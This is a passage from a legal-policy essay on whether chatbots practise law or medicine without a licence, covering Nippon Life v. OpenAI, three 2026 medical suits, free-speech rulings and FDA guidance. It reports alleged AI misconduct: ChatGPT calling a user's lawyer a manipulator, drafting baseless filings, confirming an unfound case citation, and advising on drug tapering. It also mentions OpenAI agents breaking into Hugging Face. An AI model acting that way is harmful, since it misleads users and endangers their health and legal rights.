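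A year later she told her lawyer that the settlement had resulted from errors and that she wanted to challenge it. He answered that she had signed a release and the case could not be reopened. According to the complaint by Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026), she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly concluded that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement.

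ChatGPT allegedly drafted a motion for Dela Torre. It argued that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that the full agreement, which reached her late, contained terms she had not known about. Federal rules let a judge reopen a closed case for misconduct or new evidence, but generally only within a year. Dela Torre registered to represent herself on 22 January 2025, two days before that year ended. The judge refused the motion three weeks later, saying that second thoughts were not a valid reason to reopen the case.

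Her lawyer was right about the outcome, but a procedure for asking did exist. A chatbot would have helped her by explaining the procedure, the deadline and the grounds a judge would need to see. Calling the lawyer a manipulator based on one letter is much harder to defend. That accusation was not a legal opinion, so a model trained to avoid definitive legal advice might still have made it.

Dela Torre filed 21 motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements in the first case. She also sued two other companies, and added Nippon to that lawsuit after the judge refused to reopen the first case. By the count in Nippon's complaint, she filed 44 motions, demands and similar papers in the second lawsuit, and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. Nippon blames ChatGPT for all of them. Its evidence is their style, including a scales-of-justice icon that also appears in ChatGPT's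 answers, and a citation to a 2013 decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, that Nippon could not find at the page given. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the decision, it summarized the decision as real and gave the same citation.

Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026 for interfering with the settlement contract, helping Dela Torre misuse the courts, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order permanently stopping OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. In its complaint, Nippon counts legal research as practising law, along with advice, analysis and drafting. An order on those terms could force ChatGPT to refuse most legal questions from anyone in the state, which would be close to a topic-level ban imposed by a judge.

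#### Two Illinois statutes

Illinois has two laws on unlicensed practice. The Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s, bars unlicensed persons from practising law. The Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917 bars corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish (2026) points out in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that Nippon pleaded only the Attorney Act, which fits an AI company less well.

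The older law came from a concern about pretenders. In 1841 Illinois's highest court refused to accept a document signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, and said the licensing requirement protected the litigant against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". By 1917 lawyers were competing with companies that did legal work on a large scale, and OpenAI looks much more like those companies than like the unlicensed agent.

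The Attorney Act also punishes holding oneself out as providing legal services. Nippon quotes those words in its complaint but does not allege that ChatGPT told Dela Torre it was a lawyer. The complaint quotes her calling ChatGPT a tool for people without lawyers, which suggests she was not misled about what it was. Nippon's case therefore rests on the allegation that ChatGPT personalized its help by applying the law to her dispute and writing her papers. It does not depend on whether she paid for ChatGPT.

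Nippon is also an unusual plaintiff, because licensing laws chiefly protect the client and Nippon is the client's opponent. If the filings were as baseless as Nippon alleges, its loss is real, but that loss comes from having to answer them and would have been just as large if a licensed lawyer had filed the same papers.

#### OpenAI's defence and Nippon's reply

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, it argued that ChatGPT is not a person and "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge ...". It called ChatGPT a tool and research aid that improves access to justice. It also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT, and that the judge in her cases was the right person to decide whether her arguments were proper. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance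 Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI argued that any complaint should be directed at people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions.

Nippon replied that it had sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its tools. It argued that the way OpenAI trained the model showed an intention to interfere with the settlement, and that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. It also cited legal scholars who find that AI agents show some of the behaviour courts treat as signs of intent, such as persistence and changes of strategy. OpenAI answered that persistence is not enough to show intent, which depends on whether the AI desired the result.

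Nippon then argues that OpenAI's own description of its agents contradicts the picture of a program that merely predicts words. After a swarm of these agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a goal and as acting on what they knew. The comparison with a chatbot is weak, because the agents were pursuing a goal over many steps, which is quite different from answering one person's questions.

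Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal help while denying that it can give legal advice. The two statements are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests. A tool can be useful without intending anything, and OpenAI needs to argue that ChatGPT lacks intention only against the claims that require it. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge" is harder to defend, since according to the complaint ChatGPT passed the standard bar exam with a score of 297.

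The complaint cites OpenAI's October 2025 ban on tailored advice without a professional involved as proof that the company had knowingly allowed such advice before. That inference is questionable, since earlier policies carried similar warnings, according to The Decoder. If courts did accept it, a company would take a legal risk every time it tightened its rules.

The case was still pending in October 2026. A ruling on OpenAI's motion could affect many people, because two studies that Kalish cites found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers.

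### The model, the company, the operator or the user

Someone may have practised law even though ChatGPT, as OpenAI rightly says, is not a person, and cannot be licensed by a bar or fined by a court. The earlier software cases, over Quicken Family Lawyer and LegalZoom, were about what the companies had done, and the judge in the Quicken case rejected the argument that legal practice requires personal contact with a client. ChatGPT's lack of personhood would have mattered even less if Nippon had pleaded the 1917 law, because that law is about corporations.

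Dela Torre's right to represent herself is a better defence. People may write their own court papers, just as Cara may decide whether to take a tablet. But Illinois's exemption for people who represent themselves does not cover those who help them, and Kalish thinks a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. Brumbaugh's customers were representing themselves too. OpenAI therefore has to show that ChatGPT is more like a law book or a word processor than like Brumbaugh. That is plausible when ChatGPT supplies a blank form, but harder to argue when it drafts a motion from one woman's account of how she came to sign a settlement.

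The strongest candidate for the practitioner is the company that offers the chatbot to the public. It trains or chooses the model, earns the money, and can correct a fault for every user at once. But nobody at OpenAI read Dela Torre's letter or chose an argument for her. Nippon tries to answer this by pointing to OpenAI's monitoring of chats. That is a bad basis for responsibility, because if looking for dangerous conversations made a company responsible for all the others, companies would have a reason to look less.

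New York and California differ on whom to cover when one company builds on another's model. New York's bill would exempt a developer that licenses its technology to others, so a tenants' group whose website posed as a lawyer would be liable, but the model's maker would not. California's law covers both developers and deployers. New York's approach makes sense when the operator wrote the title into its own instructions, since the model's maker may not know about it. California's makes more sense when the model claims a title without being told to, as ChatGPT did in those "As a lawyer" answers.

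Both versions of New York's bill also avoid the question of personhood. They would hold the business responsible for a chatbot's conduct if that conduct would be illegal when done by a natural person. A court would not have to decide whether software can practise medicine or know any law.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) argues that the Nippon case is really about product liability, because the problem lay in ChatGPT's design. A court could then ask whether the product was unreasonably dangerous without deciding who the practitioner was. This approach suits a design that reinforces users' anger, but it fits Nippon's losses less well, because product-liability law generally compensates for injury and property damage, and Nippon's losses were legal fees.

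### The medical suits of 2026

Patients and their families have made similar claims about medicine. Three lawsuits from 2026 allege that ChatGPT did a doctor's work, though the allegations are so far unproven.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs that can kill. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes the advice as inaccurate and "often couched with spiritual guidance". CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of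 practising medicine without a licence and failing to safeguard people who ask about their health.

The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy have also sued in California. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive, and that this was effectively practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In a third case, a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health, and that a crisis followed (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026).

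| Suit | Alleged conduct | Test it mainly leans on |
|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy | Designing one patient's schedule for coming off a drug | Personalization |
| Pulmonary embolism | Discouraging a man from seeking care, so that he delayed | Reliance |
| Mental health | Advising a man on his own treatment | Personalization |

Nothing reported about these suits suggests that ChatGPT claimed to be a doctor, but California's definition of diagnosis does not require such a claim. The same allegations about a free chatbot would be much weaker under Texas's narrower definition.

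Even if the families prove unlicensed practice, they will still need to show that the answers were careless and caused the harm, because a missing licence does not injure anyone by itself. This may be easiest to argue in the epilepsy case, since stopping anti-seizure drugs too fast can cause dangerous seizures and a patient can follow a dated schedule exactly. The answer could have given the warning without a schedule by saying that doctors usually reduce such drugs gradually and that nobody should start reducing them without the doctor who prescribed them.

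Winters's allegations are different, because reassurance can do harm even without a diagnosis or prescription. Someone with chest symptoms who is told they can wait has received advice, even if every fact in the answer is general.

### Official trials of AI practitioners

Utah has tried giving software permission to do licensed work. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company during a supervised trial. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each renewal. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the trial excludes drugs that are easily abused. Since 2020, Utah's Supreme Court has run a similar programme that lets approved companies offer legal help that would otherwise need a lawyer, some of it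 through software.

These trials establish who is responsible before anything goes wrong. The state knows which company is acting and what it may do, and can end the permission. Renewing a prescription is also a narrow task, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. Cara could get her usual tablets this way, but the permission would not cover deciding that they were making her dizzy. A state could hardly list everything a general assistant may do, because it answers whatever people ask.

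### Holding out as a rule for models

A rule that a model must never claim a licence or a professional's experience has clear advantages. Reviewers can check it by reading the answer, without knowing the user's circumstances or the law of the user's state. OpenAI's usage policy already forbids its customers to make such claims for their products. Users lose very little under the rule. Ben, for example, learns just as much about his summons from a chatbot that cannot call itself a lawyer.

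The rule needs an exception for fiction. A nursing student may want to practise with a chatbot playing a doctor, and a novelist may want it to play a dishonest surgeon. The model can play these parts if the user knows it is acting, but it should step out of character when someone sincerely asks whether a real doctor is answering, or starts to describe their own symptoms. An operator's instruction to stay in character should not override this. Companion chatbots are the hard case, because a user may invent a therapist as a game and come to depend on it months later.

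Checking for implied claims takes more judgment than searching for "I am a doctor". A company could use one model to check another's answers for phrases such as "my patients" or "in my practice", and test its products by asking "Are you licensed?" at different points in long conversations. Reviewers would still disagree about some phrases, but far less often than about whether an answer was "definitive".

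The rule is weak because it ignores the quality of the advice. On the facts alleged, obeying it perfectly would have changed nothing for Dela Torre, Winters or the woman with epilepsy. A chatbot could write "I'm not a doctor, but here is how to come off your tablets in ten days" and still comply. The disclaimer might even make the schedule more persuasive, because people tend to trust a speaker who admits a limitation.

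## Free speech and professional advice

The US First Amendment bars the government from restricting freedom of speech or of the press, so a state cannot require a licence to publish a book about eviction. But legal advice and much medical advice also consist of words, and states require licences to give it. Judges have disagreed for decades about how to reconcile these rules. Their answers affect how far a state could go to stop chatbots from giving advice.

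Courts first consider how a law selects the speech it restricts. A content-based law, which restricts speech because of its topic or message, usually faces strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. Courts are even more suspicious of viewpoint-based laws, which favour one opinion over another. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny and must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. If a law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally, the government often needs only a rational reason for it.

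### Justice White's line

The majority in *Lowe* ruled for the newsletter publisher on the wording of the Investment Advisers Act and left the constitutional question undecided. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but thought the majority had misread the Act. Chief Justice Burger and Justice Rehnquist joined his opinion, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lowe v. Securities and Exchange Commission (1985)*. White said the SEC had applied the Act to newsletters from the start. About 750 advisers registered in the first year, and 165 of them sold only uniform publications. White therefore considered Lowe an unregistered adviser and had to address the constitutional question. He concluded that the government could not stop such a person from publishing.

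White accepted that a state may license a profession whose members work by talking. In his view, that power covers people who personally take charge of a client's affairs and claim to exercise judgment for the client based on the client's circumstances. They are practising a profession, and a licensing law affects their speech only incidentally. People without that personal connection to a client are simply speaking or publishing, and the First Amendment fully protects them.

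On this view, constitutional protection depends on whether the advice is personalized. Lowe's newsletters are protected, but the advice of a planner who studies Ana's finances and tells her to move her $180,000 is not. A chatbot that reads Ben's summons has facts about his case, but whether it claims to exercise judgment on his behalf depends on what it tells him and how its maker presents it.

White spoke for only three justices, so lower courts did not have to follow him. Several appeals courts nevertheless drew on his opinion to develop a category called professional speech, which states could regulate more freely than other speech.

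### *NIFLA v. Becerra*

The Supreme Court declined to recognize professional speech as a separate category in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), or *NIFLA*. California had required some pregnancy centres to post notices telling low-income patients that the state paid for abortions, and it defended the law as a regulation of professional speech. The majority saw no persuasive reason to exempt such speech from the ordinary rules, because an exemption would let a state weaken anyone's rights simply by requiring a licence. It held that the notice would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny.

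The majority kept two exceptions. States may require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services, and may regulate professional conduct even when that incidentally restricts speech. A law requiring a chatbot to say that it is not a lawyer might fit the first exception. The majority also left open whether a state could justify other limits by proving a long tradition of them.

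*NIFLA* did not settle how to treat individual advice, because California's notice went to every patient, whatever the patient had come for. Courts considering individual advice still had to decide whether it was speech or professional conduct.

### A veterinarian's emails

Ronald Hines, a retired Texas veterinarian with a disability, answered emails from pet owners around the world, often for free. One owner sent him a video of a bird that had pulled off its leg splint. Hines replied that the bird needed a splint and explained how to make and fit one.

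Texas requires veterinarians to examine an animal, or visit the place where it lives, before diagnosing it. In 2013 the state fined Hines $500, put him on probation for a year and made him retake part of the licensing exam. His website already had a disclaimer saying that he could not offer a specific diagnosis or treatment, but this did not satisfy the state.

In *Hines v. Pardue*, Judge Don Willett (2024) ruled for Hines on behalf of a Fifth Circuit panel. The Texas rule applied only when Hines told the owner his opinion about the bird, not when he watched the video or formed that opinion, so it regulated speech directly. White would probably have seen the same facts as professional practice, because Hines was exercising judgment about one owner's animal.

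The panel found that the rule failed even intermediate scrutiny. The state's experts showed that physical examinations can reveal hidden problems, but they had no evidence that remote advice had harmed an animal. One expert had reviewed Hines's emails and could say only that he had "potentially" or "likely" done harm. The rule was also poorly suited to its purpose, because a veterinarian could satisfy it by visiting the premises without examining the animal.

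Willett added that a missed diagnosis does not actively harm an animal. That reasoning would be dangerous in human medicine, where a missed diagnosis can delay urgent treatment.

### Help with a one-page form

New York gives people sued over debts a one-page reply form, on which they tick boxes to choose their defences. Some defences are simple, such as "It is not my debt", but others require legal knowledge, such as whether the time limit for suing has passed. Volunteers for the nonprofit Upsolve would give free advice on whether to reply, which boxes to tick and how to file the form. They would follow a 12-page guide reviewed by outside experts. If someone wanted to make a claim of their own against the debt collector, the volunteer would suggest finding a lawyer.

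In *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), both sides agreed that advice from Upsolve's volunteers would be unauthorized practice of law. New York argued that it was regulating conduct, namely applying legal knowledge to a client's facts, which happens before the adviser says anything. A three-judge panel of the Second Circuit rejected that argument and concluded that individual legal advice is speech, noting that the state would hardly prosecute volunteers who worked out advice and kept it to themselves.

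But the judges considered New York's law content-neutral. It treats advice to creditors the same as advice to debtors, and leaves everyone free to discuss the law and publish guides. It applies only to speech with a particular "purpose, focus, and circumstance", namely advice directed to specific clients. The Second Circuit therefore told the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny.

Lewis Kaplan then dismissed the suit in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order* (2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group’s Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026), he found that New York had a substantial interest in protecting the public from incompetent or unethical representation. Kaplan wrote that a judge can sometimes decide this without hearing evidence, and should consider how a law addresses the overall problem rather than how much it helps in one case. The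 Fifth Circuit had looked for proof that advice like Hines's caused real harm.

Upsolve has appealed again. The Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief* supports Upsolve and describes the main question as whether New York must produce evidence that the advice would harm anyone.

### Talk therapy

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking with them. A 2019 state law forbids licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. It allows them to support a minor who is exploring their identity or undergoing gender transition.

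In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 8–1 that the law discriminated by viewpoint as applied to Chiles's conversations. Justice Gorsuch wrote that calling her words a "treatment" did not turn them into conduct. The lower courts had required only a rational reason for the law, so the Court told them to reconsider the case under much stricter scrutiny.

Justice Jackson dissented, quoting White's remark in *Lowe* that a state can still regulate a profession whose practice involves speech. She pointed to evidence that conversion therapy is ineffective and harms minors, and argued that Colorado was regulating a medical treatment carried out through speech. An advantage of her argument is that the law would treat harmful care the same way whether a professional gives it in words or with a device. The majority feared that a state could use the same reasoning to enforce whatever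 most experts currently believe, and noted that American psychiatry had classified homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952.

The table shows where the three rulings on individual advice leave the law:

| | *Hines* | *Upsolve* | *Chiles* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the advice speech? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type of restriction | Undecided | Content-neutral | Viewpoint-based |
| Scrutiny | Intermediate, which the rule failed | Intermediate | Stricter than intermediate |
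| Who was advising? | A licensed veterinarian | Volunteers without law licences | A licensed counsellor |
| Main question left open | Would strict scrutiny apply? | Does the same reasoning cover drafting court papers or appearing in court? | What scrutiny applies to viewpoint-neutral limits on care? |

Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately in *Chiles* that viewpoint-neutral limits on what health professionals say would raise a harder question. The majority noted that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession. The ruling therefore does not establish that someone without a licence may do a counsellor's work.

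### What remains of the personalization test

White distinguished professional practice from fully protected speech by whether the advice was personalized. The three rulings treat even personalized advice as speech, so personalization matters less constitutionally than it did in White's view. A state can no longer defend a ban on such advice merely by saying that the adviser applied expert knowledge to a particular person's circumstances.

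Personalization still matters in the Second Circuit, where the judges called New York's law content-neutral partly because it covers only advice to particular clients. A law requiring a licence for chatbots that tell individual tenants how to defend an eviction might survive there. A law forbidding chatbots to discuss eviction at all would restrict an entire topic, and would probably face strict scrutiny if the chatbot's answers counted as protected speech. A ban on a whole topic would be among the hardest rules for a state to defend, even though it may be the simplest for a company to write.

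The Cato Institute calls the Second Circuit's reasoning "a distinction without a difference" and argues that it would let states suppress speech on any licensed subject. That goes too far, since books and general discussion remain free. But the criticism has some merit, because officials often have to examine what people said to identify the purpose of a conversation. If Ben asks about three days' notice, only the wording of the answer may show whether he received an explanation or advice.

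The Manhattan Institute (2026) argued that *Upsolve* and *Chiles* depended on the same question, whether a law that regulates conversations by their purpose can be content-neutral. The Supreme Court did not resolve that question. It decided *Chiles* on viewpoint grounds, and had declined to hear Upsolve's case the day before, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026) reports. Three weeks later it also declined to hear Texas's appeal in *Hines*, according to the Institute for Justice, which represented Hines.

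The disagreement over evidence could therefore decide a case about chatbots. Under Kaplan's approach, New York could rely on the general risk of incompetent advice. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, a state would need evidence that chatbot advice causes harm and that the law would reduce it. Chat records would show what the chatbot said, but they might not show its effects. Texas had Hines's emails and still could not show what happened to the animals. A state would need to find out what happened to tenants who followed the advice and how similar tenants fared without it.

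Holding professionals liable for speech that has caused an injury raises fewer First Amendment problems than banning the speech in advance. The *Chiles* majority noted that a malpractice claimant must prove that the professional breached a duty and caused an injury, so speech that harms nobody does not lead to malpractice liability. Bloomberg Law's opinion piece *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* raises the possibility that lawyers now have "freer rein" to give terrible advice, but the majority's comments on malpractice suggest that an injured client could still sue. The article's prediction of many new challenges to professional rules is more plausible, because a disciplinary board can often punish a professional without proving that anyone was hurt.

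### Whether a chatbot's answer is anyone's speech

Hines, Upsolve's volunteers and Chiles are all people, whereas a company challenging a law on chatbot advice would have to show that the chatbot's answer is somebody's speech or that somebody has a right to receive it.

The company could argue that it speaks through its model, because it chooses the training material and writes rules for the answers, much as an editor sets a newspaper's policies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to display as expression. The company's argument is stronger for advice it chose in advance, such as training its model to tell dizzy users to stand up slowly, than for a sentence about Ben's summons that no employee foresaw. Justice Barrett suggested in *Moody* that a platform's decisions might similarly have less protection if it left them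 to AI.

A federal trial judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia had sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model should qualify. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never made a final ruling on either point.

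Users' rights may give companies the better argument. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request communist propaganda from abroad in writing before the post office would deliver it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to decide whether foreign senders had any. Ben could similarly claim a right to read a chatbot's explanation of eviction law without proving that the chatbot, or anyone at its company, meant to tell him something.

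A right to receive information would not guarantee Ben individual advice, because a court would still have to weigh that right against the state's reasons for restricting the answer. People in debt wanted to hear from Upsolve's volunteers, and more than 100 had signed a petition asking for the pastor's free legal help, but Kaplan still upheld the licensing law.

Relying on users' rights would also help a company avoid contradicting itself. In the *Nippon* case, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a tool without legal knowledge. If OpenAI told another judge that ChatGPT's legal answers were OpenAI's own speech, an injured user could argue that the company should be responsible for them.

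### Why a company may refuse more than the law could require

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so a company may refuse to discuss medicine at all, even if a state could not order it to refuse. Cara would have no First Amendment claim against the company, and a law forcing it to answer her might violate the company's free-speech rights. But officials may not threaten a company into silencing a chatbot. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that the government may not use such coercion to suppress speech.

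Some reasons for limiting government power apply only weakly to companies. An AI company cannot fine or imprison people who publish what its model refuses to say. A company may also know that its model is unreliable on a particular subject, which is a good reason to have it decline questions on that subject. However, a refusal rule in a widely used chatbot can affect more people than many state laws do.

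People need general information regardless of who withholds it. About a quarter of lawsuits in New York's state courts concern debt collection, and in 70% to 90% of those the person sued never responds and loses by default. Some of these people do not owe the money. Upsolve already offers free online education on debt and other legal problems, which reaches more than 150,000 people a month, and the people who write it do not need law licences. A chatbot that refused to explain the time limit for suing would withhold information that New York expects people to understand when they use its own form.

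The *Chiles* majority's concern about enforced agreement also applies to companies, though less strongly. Expert opinion can be wrong, so a chatbot should be able to explain a serious criticism of current medical practice. But a company, unlike a government, does not have to be neutral between viewpoints. It can instruct its model to say plainly that a treatment is ineffective and dangerous, and to refuse to provide it while still explaining the evidence.

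A company could also adopt the Fifth Circuit's demand for evidence. Before making its model refuse a kind of question, it could check whether the answers cause real harm, whether refusing would reduce that harm, and whether a warning or a narrower rule would work as well. A ban on general explanations of eviction would be hard to justify under this test. But the company should not always wait for proof of injury. It already knows that stopping some drugs suddenly can be fatal, which is reason enough to prevent its model from writing schedules for coming off them.

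## Risk, urgency and whether the user can check the answer

None of the four legal tests directly measures what happens if an answer is wrong. A rival approach starts from that. Under it, a company would decide how its model should respond by considering five questions, applied here to Ana, Ben and Cara:

| | Ana: should I move my $180,000? | Ben: when is my reply due? | Cara: should I skip tonight's dose? |
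|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm could a wrong answer do? | Tax penalties and higher fees | He could lose the case and his home | Possibly serious, depending on the drug |
| How soon? | Months or years | Days | Hours |
| Could anyone undo it? | Perhaps, but her old plan may not take the money back | Sometimes, if a judge agrees to reopen the case | Not if she is badly hurt |
| Can the user check the answer? | The fees and penalties, yes | Only if he knows which days count | Hardly at all |
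| What other help is there? | An adviser, for a fee | Legal aid, if it has room | A pharmacist, usually free |

Considering one question alone can mislead. Cara's decision is the most urgent, but she can phone a pharmacist. Ben has a few days and may have nobody to ask, so a refusal could harm him more.

### Medical software for professionals

US law already takes much of this approach to medical software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software intended to help diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some of the software that helps professionals make decisions about patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

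- It does not analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

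The condition on images and signals depends on the type of data, not on the risk. Software that used a single blood-pressure reading from Cara's records could stay within the exclusion, but software that analyzed the trace from her heart monitor would be a device, even if its conclusion were harmless.

Under the condition on recommendations, software may give a doctor a list of treatments, even a ranked one, but may not replace or direct the doctor's judgment. In non-binding guidance from January 2026, the FDA said it no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* lists this among the main changes from the 2022 guidance. The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January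 and replaced it with the current version on 29 January.

To make review possible, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in testing. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data. A chatbot could similarly tell Ben, "I have assumed that you received the summons on Monday. If you received it later, your deadline may be later too."

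Review also takes time. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because the software did not suggest acting. Urgency makes this bias worse, so in the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the review condition.

Two pairs of examples in the guidance show how urgency affects FDA oversight. Software can estimate a patient's risk of future heart problems from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test without attracting FDA enforcement. The FDA will oversee the software if it predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours. Likewise, software may suggest a care plan for chronic back pain without FDA oversight, but not for back pain after an injury that may need immediate treatment. The patient, the doctor and the software company's fee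 could be the same in both examples in each pair, so none of the four legal tests would distinguish them.

### Medical software for patients

The exclusion covers only recommendations to professionals. An app that gave Cara's doctor a ranked list of possible causes of her dizziness could fall outside FDA regulation, but an app that gave Cara the same list would be a device, even if it explained every step. It might still be legal without FDA approval, because the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software. The agency also says it supports wider access to safe and effective decision tools for patients.

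In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It suggests that a practical reason for treating patients differently from professionals is that patients may be less able to judge whether an answer is reliable. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers this consistent with the review condition for professionals' software.

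The paper proposes assessing risk on two scales. One runs from giving information, through directing someone to act, to taking action. The other measures how serious the harm could be if someone relied on a wrong output. These invented outputs for Cara show how the scales combine:

| | Minor harm if wrong | Serious harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information | "Dehydration can make people dizzy." | "These are the warning signs of a stroke." |
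| Directs action | "Drink a glass of water." | "You don't need an ambulance." |
| Takes action | Sets a reminder to drink water | Cancels her prescription |

The FDA recognizes that the shift from informing to directing may be gradual. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific or personalized, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. This is a useful correction to rules that depend partly on whether an answer sounds definitive, such as the one in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec. A conversation can also move gradually from general information to instructions, so a company would need to assess the whole exchange.

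The FDA's discussion paper does not settle whether a general chatbot is a medical device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices. Hall Render advises companies to consider what their tools realistically tell people as well as what the companies claim about them, so a company's description of its product may not settle the question either.

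FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is for discussion only and proposes no change in policy. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and the agency received hundreds of responses, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

*Curbside Chatbots* found that many models answered clinicians as a colleague would in a consultation, but gave lay people simplified, hedged advice about the same case. Simpler language may help Cara understand an answer, but she can't check it if the model also leaves out the reasons for it.

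### What legal experts weighed

No similar federal regime covers legal software, but researchers have asked lawyers what a chatbot should consider. For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (2024), Cheong, Xia and colleagues held seven workshops in August 2023 with 20 legal experts, including practising lawyers, academics and law students. The researchers prepared 33 realistic queries in areas such as housing, employment, family and criminal law, many adapted from a Reddit forum. Each expert chose a few queries and either picked from seven types of response, ranging from a warning or refusal to a recommended action, or wrote their own.

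The researchers sorted the experts' concerns into 25 considerations under four headings, which they call dimensions:

| Dimension | Examples of what experts considered | What it could mean for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Location, legal knowledge, access to help, reliability of their account | Can he get a lawyer before the hearing? |
| The query | Missing facts, complexity of the law, stakes, type of answer wanted | Does he want an explanation or a prediction? |
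| The AI's capabilities | Accuracy, confidentiality, accountability, bias | Could his landlord obtain the chat in court? |
| The impact | Effects on the user and on other people | Could the advice harm a flatmate? |

One expert also distinguished law from medicine by how easily people can act on advice. Someone with legal advice can fire an employee or file a complaint the same day, whereas a patient usually needs a professional to carry out a treatment. The contrast is useful but incomplete, because patients can act on some medical advice alone, as Cara could by skipping a tablet.

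Although the experts considered many factors, most still preferred responses that gave relevant information or helped users work through a question. Few chose responses that recommended an action, and none chose a content warning alone. Some thought the model should not apply the law to the user's facts, predict the outcome or weigh costs against benefits, so that it would avoid giving a legal opinion. This restriction is close to the personalization test, and it would stop a chatbot from telling Ben that his notice looks defective.

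The experts disagreed about how far a chatbot should go, and those who used AI more were more open to tailored answers. Some of their caution concerned the accuracy of 2023 models and may not apply to current ones, but their objections about confidentiality and accountability do not depend on a model's capability. Their most practical suggestion was that a chatbot ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does in a first meeting. One expert warned that narrowing down the facts and applying rules to them would start to make the AI "your lawyer".

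### Whether people make better decisions with AI

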